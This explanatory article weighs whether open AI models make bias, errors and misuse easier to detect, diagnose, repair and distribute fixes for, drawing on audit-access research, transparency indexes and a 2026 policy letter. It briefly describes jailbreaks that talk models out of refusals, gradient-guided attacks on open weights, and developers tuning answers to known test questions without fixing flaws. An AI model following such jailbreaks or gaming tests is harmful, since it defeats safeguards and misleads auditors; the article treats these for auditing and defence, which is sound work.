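# Do open AI models make bias, errors and misuse easier to find and fix?

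## What can be opened in a model, and what finding and fixing a fault involves

An open AI model is one whose developer publishes some or all of the parts that other people need to run it, study it and change it. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which take in text and produce text. Some developers let outsiders use a model only through the company's own service. Others put the trained model online for anyone to download, and a few also publish the data they trained it on. Supporters of openness argue that when more people can examine a model, somebody finds and fixes its biases and errors sooner. Critics doubt that people can learn enough from a downloaded model to do this, and they add that people who want to misuse it can download it too.

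### Weights, training data and training code

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. To answer a question, the model converts the text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.

Training sets the weights. The developer usually starts with random weights, has the model predict the next token in a passage, and compares the prediction with the token that follows. A standard procedure then calculates how the error L would change if each weight w rose a little, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. The developer repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so the finished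 file contains no line that corresponds to a rule such as "prefer graduates of this university", even if the model behaves as though it had one.

Training data is everything the developer uses to train a model, and it comes in stages. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists four, in order: a large body of general text (pretraining), narrower collections such as code and mathematics, examples of good answers, and comparisons that mark one answer as better than another. A fault can enter at any of these stages.

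Training code filters the data, removes duplicates, runs the training and tests the result. Zingg and colleagues call this code and its documentation the pipeline. Some developers also publish their settings, logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training). Researchers have not agreed on how much of this a developer must release for the pipeline to count as open.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

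Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude models, only through a service run by the developer or a partner. The user types a request on a website, or sends it through an API (which lets one program send requests to another), and receives an output. The weights stay on the company's servers. Some developers also sell limited fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private variant.

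A developer that hosts a model decides how long others can use or fine-tune it. OpenAI will stop accepting new jobs on its self-serve fine-tuning platform on 6 January 2027, according to *Deprecations*, its public list of retirements. The company normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview version. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) point out in *The Use of Open Models in Research* that once a developer withdraws a version, nobody can replicate findings about it.

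Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. For example, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had put the model's weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anyone with a copy can read every weight, record the model's internal activity as it processes text, fine-tune it without asking permission, or merge it with another model. The licence may forbid some uses, but Moonshot cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

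Hardware is the practical limit on working with an open model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model in the "3T-class", meaning it has roughly three trillion weights, far too many for a personal computer. Miller and colleagues surveyed the use of open models in research, and most of the models they covered have between 7 and 70 billion weights and run on one graphics processor or a small cluster.

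A fully open model comes with its weights, all or most of its training data, and its training code. On 24 July 2026, two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre (CSCS) released Apertus 1.5, which CSCS (2026) describes as open in its data, code and development process. Users can inspect the data the model learned from, but there is a lot of it. The developers trained the first Apertus models on 15 trillion tokens, according to the paper *Apertus*.

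Olmicro, a suite of five small models that the American research institute Ai2 released on 30 November 2026, is at the other end of the scale. *Introducing Olmicro* lists 1,707 published checkpoints, so a researcher can look for when in training a behaviour first appeared. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on a single machine with eight graphics processors, so many university laboratories could repeat it in full.

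| What an outsider can do | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send inputs and read outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune the model | Only if the developer offers it, within set limits | Yes | Yes |
| Read the weights and record internal activity | Hardly at all | Yes | Yes |
| Keep using a version the developer has withdrawn | No | Yes | Yes |
| Search the training data | No | No | Yes, or most of it |
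| Rerun the training | No | No | Yes, with enough hardware |

Real releases do not always fit these columns. The European Open Source AI Index rates models on many separate items, including data, weights, training code, documentation and licences, and a developer can open some and withhold others. Zingg and colleagues note that ALIA, a Spanish model, has open weights and an open pipeline but closed data. They count NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 as fully transparent, although NVIDIA lacks the right to redistribute some of the data. Even a developer that publishes everything may have trained its model partly on text generated by a closed model.

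The everyday label "open source" makes these distinctions even less clear. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI, which requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that met this requirement. When a news story calls a model open, usually little more than the weights has been released.

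### Four kinds of access

Openness concerns what a developer publishes to everybody, while access concerns what a particular person can get at. A company can keep a model closed and still show its weights to an auditor it has chosen. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of access, three of them familiar from software testing.

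Black-box access means a person can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. They have to infer everything else about the model from those outputs. Anyone with a Claude account has this kind of access to Claude.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings. For instance, a developer might reveal the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or the activity of some of its internal units. How much developers reveal varies.

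White-box access is the ability to read and change a model's weights and internal activity, including by fine-tuning. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has it. A developer can come close to granting it for a closed model by letting an auditor run any procedure on the weights but not copy them, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access.

Outside-the-box access is access to information about how a system was built and is used, including training data, code, the developer's internal tests and deployment records. It is independent of the other three kinds of access, so someone can have a model's weights without knowing how it was built or used, or have extensive documentation without being able to run the model.

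A fully open release therefore gives everyone white-box access and much of the outside-the-box kind. It cannot give all of the latter, because the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in a given hospital or personnel department, holds the records of what the model did there, and the developer may never have had them.

How much access is enough depends on the purpose. Inspection here means examining a model with whatever its developer has published. An audit is a more demanding, structured evaluation against a stated standard, with enough access to support its conclusion.

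### Bias, error and misuse

A model can make errors, be biased or be misused. An error is a wrong output, such as a chatbot giving a taxpayer the wrong filing deadline. One case is enough to establish an error, provided someone knows the right answer.

Bias is systematically worse treatment of a group. A model that scores CVs is biased if it tends to give lower marks to applicants with foreign-sounding names than to others with the same experience. Each score may look defensible by itself, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares many of them. (The categories overlap. A transcription program that mishears one regional accent more often than the rest makes errors, and their distribution is a bias.)

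Misuse is harmful use by a person. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a user who talks a model out of its refusals to get instructions for building a weapon. The output may be accurate and what the user wanted. Developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards, meaning training and filters that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, or by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot took a similar precaution, cutting hacking data before it released the model's weights.

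The difference matters for repair because an employer with a biased or error-prone model generally has reason to install a corrected one, while a person who uses a model to write malware has good reason to keep the old copy.

### The four steps from fault to repair

Finding and fixing a fault involves detecting it, diagnosing its cause, repairing it, and getting the repair into the copies in use. Different people may be able to do each task.

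Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen CVs. The model scores each application, and a recruiter reads only those above a cut-off. Applicants from one ethnic group get through less often than equally qualified applicants from another.

Bias is hard for applicants to detect because each of them sees only one rejection. The employer can compare pass rates across groups, if it records applicants' groups, or submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name. If 430 of 1,000 CVs pass under one set of names and 370 of the same 1,000 pass under the other, the names affected the results. This paired test needs only black-box access, so the employer can run it on a closed or open-weight model. An outside researcher can also test both kinds, but normally lacks the employer's instructions and cut-off, and so has to test an imitation of the hiring tool. New York City already requires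 bias audits of automated hiring tools.

Diagnosis means finding out where the gap comes from. The employer's instructions might be at fault, for example because they ask for "cultural fit". The employer might have fine-tuned the model on its own past hiring decisions, which favoured the same group. Or the model might have learned an association between names and competence from its original training data. The employer can check the instructions by rewriting them and repeating the test. To investigate a closed model further, it needs help from the developer or from an auditor to whom the developer has given access. With an open-weight model, anyone with the skill and the hardware can record the model's internal activity on two paired CVs and look for where the recordings diverge. Only the developer can trace the association back to particular training texts, unless the model is fully open.

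To repair the fault, an employer with a closed model can change how it uses the model, for example by stripping names from the CVs, rewording the instructions or having a recruiter read more of the rejected applications. Only the developer can change the weights, apart from whatever a fine-tuning service allows. If the model is open-weight, the employer, a consultant or a university group can change the weights without the developer's involvement. Whoever makes the change then has to run the paired test again, because a change that helps one group may do nothing for another.

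The closed model has its clearest advantage in the last step, distribution, because its developer runs it centrally and can eventually force every customer to switch to a new version. This may take time, since companies often keep older versions running beside the new one. OpenAI, for example, will not switch off its August 2025 version of GPT-5 until 11 December 2026, and a customer who stays with that version keeps its faults until then.

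The developer of an open-weight model cannot correct every copy itself. It can publish corrected weights, and so can the university group, but each employer has to hear of them, trust them and install them. Zingg and colleagues observe that there is no established way to push a patch to downloaded models, and that an update may not work on a copy its user has already modified. An employer that repairs its own copy solves its problem the same day, but other employers with the same model still have the fault.

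People disagree about whether publishing a model's weights, with or without its data and code, makes someone more likely to take a fault through all four steps, and whether that gain outweighs the help the release gives to people who mean harm. One view is that it does, because many more people can detect, diagnose and repair faults. A second is that weights alone are not enough to complete a diagnosis, and that auditors need training data and deployment records, which the developer and deployer of a closed model could also show them. A third is that repairs do not reach the copies that matter, while attackers can use the weights from the day of release.

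## The case that open models are scrutinised better

Supporters of open models argue that far more people can examine a model if anyone can download it. They add that outsiders can use stronger methods than asking the model questions, that they do not need the developer's permission, and that other people can repeat their work on the same unchanged model.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues make this argument in detail in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Five of them work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and three for Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops open-weight models and so has a stake in the conclusion. They write that independent researchers, regulators, civil society groups and companies that build on an open model can search it for bugs and biases and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims. They add that red teams (people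 who attack a system to find its weaknesses) can practise with the tools that real attackers would use. Researchers can also replicate one another's work, and those with little money can build on existing models.

Tse and colleagues concede that no one can reproduce a model's training from its weights alone, and they say the benefits do not settle whether a developer should release a particular model. Almost everything on their list is something outsiders *can* do, which does not show how many people actually examine large models.

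### Many eyes in software

The argument from numbers comes from open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. In *Release Early, Release Often*, the programmer Eric Raymond tried to explain why Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds was developing with volunteers across the internet, had so few bugs. His explanation, which he named Linus's Law, was that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that somebody soon understands each bug and knows how to fix it.

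Raymond reasoned that users put a program under different kinds of stress and search for problems with different tools. They can also search at the same time, since each of them has to talk to a coordinating developer but hardly at all to the others. Torvalds objected to Raymond's first wording, saying that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder. Raymond accepted the correction but maintained that finding and understanding a problem both tend to happen quickly.

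Simple arithmetic shows why the number of examiners might matter so much. Suppose each examiner has a probability p of spotting a certain fault, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of n examiners spots it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, ten examiners have about a 10% chance between them, and 500 have more than a 99% chance. But examiners are not independent if they all run the same standard tests, because they will miss the same faults. And if a fault takes special skill to recognise, p is close to zero for most people, so adding more of them barely raises the chance of finding it.

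In 2014, Andrew Meneely and colleagues tested whether having more reviewers makes security flaws less likely in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. They analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities that reviewers had missed before release. According to the abstract on their department's publications list at the Rochester Institute of Technology, files reviewed by more developers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had worked on fixing vulnerabilities before. These results suggest that reviewers' experience matters more than their number. They don't show that extra reviewers cause flaws, since a team may well send its riskiest files to more people.

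Finding flaws can also take a long time. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied 11 open-source projects in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* Vulnerabilities stayed in the code for four years on average before anyone found and fixed them, according to an announcement by their university, TU Darmstadt (*Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*). The average was about two years in Chromium and seven in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encryption.

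Some evidence does support Raymond. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed the operating system OpenBSD over 22 years and the browser Firefox over nine, and found that both became less vulnerable with age. Neither was compared with a closed program, though, so the improvement could be due to age or good management rather than openness. Comparisons that do include closed programs have not shown a clear advantage for either kind. In a blog post, *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2020) pointed out that open code is available for people to evaluate, but that does not mean anyone has evaluated it.

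The saying is also hard to apply to AI. Raymond quotes an older observation that more users find more bugs, and by that measure the popular closed chatbots do very well, because hundreds of millions of people use them. An open release adds people who can look inside the model. Critics doubt that this helps as much as it does in software, since nobody can read a list of weights the way a programmer reads source code.

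### Testing for bias without asking

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy. In *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, a chapter of its 2024 report on open-weight models, it wrote that testing models for bias and discrimination is "significantly enhanced" when anyone can download the weights, because more researchers can then look for biases and work on removing them.

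NTIA also cited the civil-rights movement's long history of collaborative testing. Its example was the Justice Department's Fair Housing Testing Program, which began work in 1992. In a typical housing test, two people with similar incomes but different ethnic backgrounds ask a landlord about the same apartment, and the organisers compare the answers.

The comparison is a good one, but it supports a narrower claim than NTIA's. Housing testers observe only what the landlord says and does, not the landlord's files. This is black-box access, and the paired test of CVs described earlier works the same way on a closed model. But testers don't need the landlord's consent, and a researcher who has downloaded a model doesn't need the developer's consent to run a million paired CVs through it. The developer of a closed model can limit the number of requests, charge for each one or close the researcher's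 account.

NTIA relied mainly on comments from organisations for evidence. Civil-rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote about the need for audits and transparency in general. Hugging Face argued that "maximally open systems" help people find flaws and biases, but it meant systems with open training data and evaluation methods as well as open weights. Google gave the most concrete example, a method researchers developed to reduce gender bias in BERT, an early language model with public weights. The chapter contains no count of biases found by outsiders and no comparison between open and closed models.

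In the same chapter, NTIA acknowledged that openness may make discrimination worse. If a developer has trained a model to give less biased answers, someone who downloads it can undo that training by fine-tuning. Companies and public bodies can also use an open model in decisions that affect people's rights, with little oversight and nobody able to monitor the results. NTIA thought more research was needed to tell whether open models substantially change the risk. Its two positions are compatible, because researchers may get better at finding bias in the original model while bias in the modified copies grows.

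### What researchers do with the weights

In a survey of open models in research published in October 2025, Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) looked for evidence for the common belief that open models help researchers. They chose eight families of open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and searched a database for papers that named one of them in the title or abstract. They took up to 100 of the most cited papers for each family, about 550 in total, dating from 2019 to 2024. In 258 of these, the researchers had used a model in a way that required its weights.

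For comparison, Miller and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models, mainly GPT-4 and Claude 3, and found 137 in which researchers had used one. They then sorted all the uses of open and closed models into eight categories.

| Use | What it involves | Does it need the weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Sending inputs and studying outputs | No | Not counted |
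| Fine-tuning | Adapting a model to a task or subject | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination | Studying weights and internal activity | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression | Making a model smaller or cheaper to run | Always | 27% |
| Modification | Other changes, such as letting a model handle longer texts | Always | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Adding general knowledge from a large body of text | Always | 8% |
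| Combination | Merging models or parts of them | Always | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Testing a model on different machines | Always | 1% |

Five of the eight uses are therefore possible only with the weights. In the papers on closed models, researchers did almost nothing but prompt. The only exceptions were eight papers in which researchers fine-tuned a model through OpenAI's service, and Miller and colleagues had to search for those separately. Researchers who have the weights also don't need permission from a company that can change its terms. While the CSET study was under way, OpenAI cut the maximum amount of data a customer could upload to its service from 1 gigabyte to 512 megabytes.

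The count of five in eight is weaker evidence about faults than it may seem, because most of the five uses are engineering, such as compressing a model to fit on a phone or merging it with one that reads X-rays. Diagnosing or repairing a fault mostly involves examination and fine-tuning, which some closed services offer in a restricted form. Miller and colleagues list tests for bias under prompting, the only use that never requires the weights.

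Some of the papers find a fault and go most of the way to fixing it. Researchers in Singapore studied how Llama 2 and Mistral models respond to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They examined the models layer by layer, identified several layers critical for safety, and edited them, which they could not have done through a service that only returns text. The edited models resisted jailbreaks better and performed about as well as before on ordinary requests.

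However, Miller and colleagues did not measure how many faults researchers found or how many anyone fixed. They recorded how researchers handled a model and deliberately left out what the research was for, so a fine-tuning paper that exposed a serious bias would count the same as one that improved a model's chemistry answers. They also discarded papers that only prompted an open model, so the percentages describe only work that needed the weights and don't show what share of all research on open models needed them. The study covers only published research, so it leaves out a hospital that finds and corrects an error in its own copy of a model without publishing the work.

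### Repeating a result on the same model

An outsider who reports a fault has to convince others that it is real, and later that a fix has worked. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that closed models are generally a poor basis for such claims. They describe three problems.

A closed model may change while keeping the same name. In one test, researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, and performance differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat that part of the test. With an open-weight model, a second group can run the same file as the first. The second group still needs to know the first group's software and hardware settings, which can also alter the results.

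The credit assignment problem arises because a chatbot includes more than a language model. The developer may add hidden instructions to the user's question, let the model search the web, or filter the answer. If a chatbot stops making insulting remarks about some group, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer retrained the model or added a filter. This matters because customers who reach the same model by another route may not have the filter. Anyone with the weights can run the model by itself and check whether it still makes the remarks.

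Michaelov and colleagues point out that text output conceals most of what a model computes. In their example, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something else. "Leaves" would be an odd but possible next word, while "water" would be physically absurd. A researcher with the weights can read the probability the model gives to each word, even if the model would have written neither. The same method makes a test for bias more sensitive. Suppose a model recommends an interview for both of two paired CVs, but with a probability of 95% for one name and 70% for the other. A single pair of answers would look identical, so a researcher who saw only the text would have to repeat the question many times to notice the gap.

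Michaelov and colleagues accept that closed models have some use in research. One harmful answer proves that a model can produce it, so a single well-documented case can establish an error in a closed model. They also consider it reasonable to study the products people use when the subject is harm, including gender bias. Closed models provide the weakest evidence for claims that depend on a rate or a comparison, as most claims about bias do.

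Part of this weakness results from companies' business decisions. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that a company could let users choose an exact version and guarantee that it stays available, or offer its language model without the surrounding system, as OpenAI once did with GPT-3. Outsiders could then do much of this work without a public release. Open weights also leave gaps, because a researcher who has only the weights may not know whether the test questions were in the model's training data, which would make its score misleading.

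### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026 the argument became part of a dispute over American policy. A White House official had accused Moonshot AI of training its open-weight model Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5, a technique called distillation, and the Treasury secretary had raised the possibility of sanctions. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), an open letter published by 25 companies and organisations on 24 July, urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, became the letter's most visible advocate by making it the subject of his first post on X, although Microsoft shepherded it, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

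Most of the letter is about competition and access, but the signatories also say openness is perhaps "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They write that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while a broad community can examine open-weight models, identify their vulnerabilities, develop safeguards and improve them over time. They argue that open-source software has already shown that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. They admit that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

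The signatories give no example of a fault that outsiders found or repaired in an open model, and they do not mention bias. They also move from open source to open weights without discussing the difference. Linux volunteers had the source code, but someone who downloads an open-weight model may have neither its training data nor its training code. The letter asks the government to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, but it does not ask developers to publish the data used to train their own models.

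The first signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's copy. They now included OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but still not Anthropic.

Many of the signatories stand to gain commercially from wider use of open models. Nvidia would sell more chips, as Shepard (2026) observed in *Fortune*. Meta and Mistral develop open models, and Hugging Face distributes them. The companies that did not sign at first also had commercial interests. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would each benefit if Washington blocked Chinese developers of open models, and Lichtenberg (2026) reported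 that OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the government about the risks of such models. OpenAI later signed the letter, which does not commit it to releasing the weights of its own leading models.

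## The case that an audit needs more than the weights

The companies behind the July letter assume that people who have a model's weights can examine it well enough to make it safer. Critics accept that outsiders can learn a lot from the weights, but say that this is not an audit. An auditor has to establish whether a system meets a standard, and much of the evidence for that is in the developer's and the deployer's records, which are not released with the weights.

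Casper and colleagues make this case in the most detail. They listed the techniques auditors use and worked out which kind of access each one requires. Their list, slightly condensed, looks like this:

| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions, handwritten attacks, automated attacks that use only outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
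| Attacks guided by the model's probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by gradients, or made on internal activity | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Studying internal mechanisms | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evaluating the developer's methods | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluating the training data | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Using the source code | No | No | No | No | Yes |
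| Choosing tests that complement the developer's own | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Copying the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |

An attack is an input designed to make the model fail. An auditor who has the weights can pick an answer the model should refuse to give and calculate how small changes to the input affect the probability of that answer. These calculations, called gradients, guide the auditor to attacks that no person would think of trying, some of which look like gibberish.

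A company could let an auditor use all the white-box techniques on a closed model without letting anyone copy the weights, as the column for de facto white-box access shows.

### What the weights leave out

Four of the techniques need outside-the-box access, and the weights do not help with any of them. Casper and colleagues give reasons for each. An auditor who knows that a developer trained its model on the judgements of an unrepresentative group can guess which biases to test for, but the weights contain no record of who was in that group. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse, that others had overlooked.

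The developer's own test results show an auditor what the developer has already checked, and so where else to look. If the developer says it has corrected a flaw, the auditor can judge the correction much better with the data used to make it and the versions of the model from before and after. Source code mostly saves time, because finding settings that fine-tune a large model properly can take weeks or months, and the developer has already done it.

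The list has no separate row for deployment, but deployment records matter too. Without them, an auditor can test a CV-scoring model but cannot find out how many applicants it has turned away or how often recruiters overrule it.

A "yes" in the table means only that a technique is possible. Casper and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that nobody could yet explain in detail how a leading model works internally, so white-box access was less useful in practice than the number of techniques suggests. Experiments are needed to show whether these techniques find faults that questioning the model misses.

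### What turns an inspection into an audit

Someone inspecting a model can look for anything and stop at any time, but an auditor has to reach a verdict that other people can rely on. That requires several things that no developer can publish along with a model.

An audit needs a standard to judge the model against, and New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, shows how hard it is to write one. An employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias before first use and every year afterward, and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The city's rules also call for enough data to make the result "statistically significant", but Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules don't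 specify what the auditor should presume before seeing the data.

That omission can decide the outcome. In Cen and Alur's notation, a tool f complies with a limit on the gap between two groups if g(f) ≤ 0, where

g(f) = |selection rate for group 1 − selection rate for group 2| − η

and η is the largest gap the standard allows. Suppose η is five percentage points, 1,000 people from each group apply, and the tool passes 430 from one group and 370 from the other. The gap is six points, but with samples of this size the margin of error is about four points either way. The auditor cannot show that the true gap exceeds five points, or that it does not. The employer therefore passes if the auditor presumes compliance, and fails if the auditor presumes a breach. With 20,000 applicants from each group and the same selection rates, the auditor could prove the breach. Cen and Alur conclude that under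 a presumption of compliance, employers have an incentive to hand over as little data as they can.

An auditor also has to examine the whole system that makes the decisions, because the employer's instructions, cut-off, filters and other software can hide a fault in the model or introduce a new one. New York's rules are unclear about whether the audit covers only the hiring tool or the whole decision, including the recruiter's part. The system may also change after the audit. A system whose components keep changing is even harder to evaluate than a black box, and Casper and colleagues call it a "black cloud".

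Open models make it easier for auditors to be independent. Cen and Alur distinguish auditors hired by a company from third parties such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. Companies can shop around for a lenient auditor, as Casper and colleagues warn, and auditors who depend on fees know this. A university group that downloads a model does not depend on its developer for fees. But it has to find its own money and computing power, and looking for faults in other people's models rarely brings in income.

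Finally, an audit needs someone who is obliged to act on its findings. Violations of the New York law can cost up to $1,500 each. If a researcher reports bias in a downloaded model, the report alone does not oblige the developer to correct the weights or anyone running a copy to stop using it.

### Black-box access as the minimum

Cen and Alur ask what minimum access an auditor should accept. They compare four things a company could show: its training data, its training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (the architecture and the way its parts connect, without the weights), and the trained model. They conclude that only the trained model provides firm evidence about the system under audit, because developers can use the same data or the same procedure to produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness.

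Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's formula for ranking posts. Around 2017, it gave "reactions", such as the angry-face emoji, five times the weight of a "like". This amplified emotional content, and Facebook's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the formula might have led Facebook to reconsider it. But nobody could have worked out from the formula alone exactly what users would see.

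Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, the weakest form of access to a trained model. They compare it to crash-testing a car without taking it apart. The company keeps its trade secrets, the auditor can try situations that have not yet come up, and the same test still works when the developer changes the architecture. This makes black-box testing easy enough to repeat often and apply to many systems.

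Cen and Alur overstate one advantage, though, when they write that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Cen and Alur themselves list protection against manipulation among the unsolved problems.

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues accept that querying a system is useful. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. They also concede, citing Casper and colleagues, that deeper access may reveal more about how to correct a fault. The papers disagree about how much access auditors need beyond black-box testing. Cen and Alur think auditors often do not need the whole training process, and that tailoring an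 audit to every system would be impossible at scale. Casper and colleagues fear that weak audits will win public trust they don't deserve, and that black-box access will become the norm because companies prefer it. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing.

Much of the disagreement arises because audits have different purposes. Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access to measure selection rates under the New York law. An auditor looking for a rare failure, or trying to trace a bias to its source, needs more access. In either case, someone who has downloaded a model's weights may still lack even black-box access, because they cannot send a CV through the employer's system.

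### How little open-weight developers disclose

Developers could make up for some of this by publishing information about their data and methods alongside the weights. Most of the best-known ones publish little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria for what they disclose about their leading models. Five of these companies had released the weights of the model that was scored.

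| Developer | Total (out of 100) | How it acquired the data | Properties of the data | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (open) | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs (open) | 66 | 92% | 0% | 71% |
| DeepSeek (open) | 32 | 17% | 20% | 0% |
| Meta (open) | 31 | 33% | 20% | 29% |
| Alibaba (open) | 26 | 17% | 20% | 0% |
| Average of the eight closed developers | 35 | 18% | 5% | 45% |

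The open developers average 50 points, well above the closed ones, but IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. The median score is 32 for open developers and 37 for closed ones. Writer, an American company that sells a closed model to businesses, scored 72. Only IBM released code that others could use to train and run its model. None of the 13 developers adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the questions used to test their models.

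The last column bears on whether anyone will act on a finding. It covers, for example, whether a company explains how outsiders can report flaws, says when it would take legal action against researchers who test its model in good faith, and discloses serious incidents. DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models anyone can inspect, met none of these criteria.

The scores partly measure willingness to take part. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not submit reports, so Wan and colleagues compiled theirs from public sources, whereas IBM and AI21 Labs wrote their own and could add new information. Meta also wrote its own, but still scored 31. The average for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but Wan and colleagues had also made many of the criteria stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell too, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The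 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, assessed individual models instead of companies. They applied 24 of the Index's criteria, nearly all about pretraining data, methods and computing power, to 41 releases from 17 model families. The 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.19 criteria, and none met more than ten. The 14 fully open releases met an average of 16.07. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that part of this gap comes from the definition of "fully open", because publishing data and code both qualifies a release as fully open and counts toward the criteria.

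Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 disclosed how much data the developer had used, but only five met the criterion for how the developer had acquired the data, and only two met the one for the mix of languages. None described the data well enough for someone else to reproduce it. An auditor investigating why a model treats speakers of some language badly would usually know that it was trained on trillions of words, but not how many were in that language.

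Companies do not reliably disclose more with each new release either. Islam and Zaman compared successive releases within ten model families and found that the score fell in 11 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score dropped from 6 to 3 over six releases. Meta named the sources of Llama 1's training data and the share from each, but gave no equivalent breakdown for Llama 2 or Llama 3.1. A lower score shows only that the newer model's documents leave out information and do not refer back to an earlier account that still applies. The company may not have withdrawn what it had already published.

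The account of training data that was missing from all sixteen open releases in Mozilla's 2026 review does not require a developer to release its full training datasets, as Mozilla noted in a blog post about the Open Source Initiative's definition. The sixteen do not represent every open release, though, since the developers of fully open models such as Apertus do publish their data.

### Ai2's argument for full openness

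The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that people cannot properly study or modify an AI system with the weights alone. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that researchers also need the data, code, checkpoints, evaluations and training process to reproduce results, investigate a model's behaviour and check claims about its safety, and that without these they have to rely on the developer's assurances.

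Ai2 supports this with studies of its own fully open Olmo models. Researchers have used them to investigate demographic bias in clinical applications, how models reason about drug names, and whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on. Another group showed that paraphrased copies of test questions in the training data can make a model look better than it is. Ai2 writes that a fully open model was essential in every case. This is clear for the test questions, because finding the copies requires searching the training data. Ai2 does not explain which part of the clinical bias work needed more than the weights.

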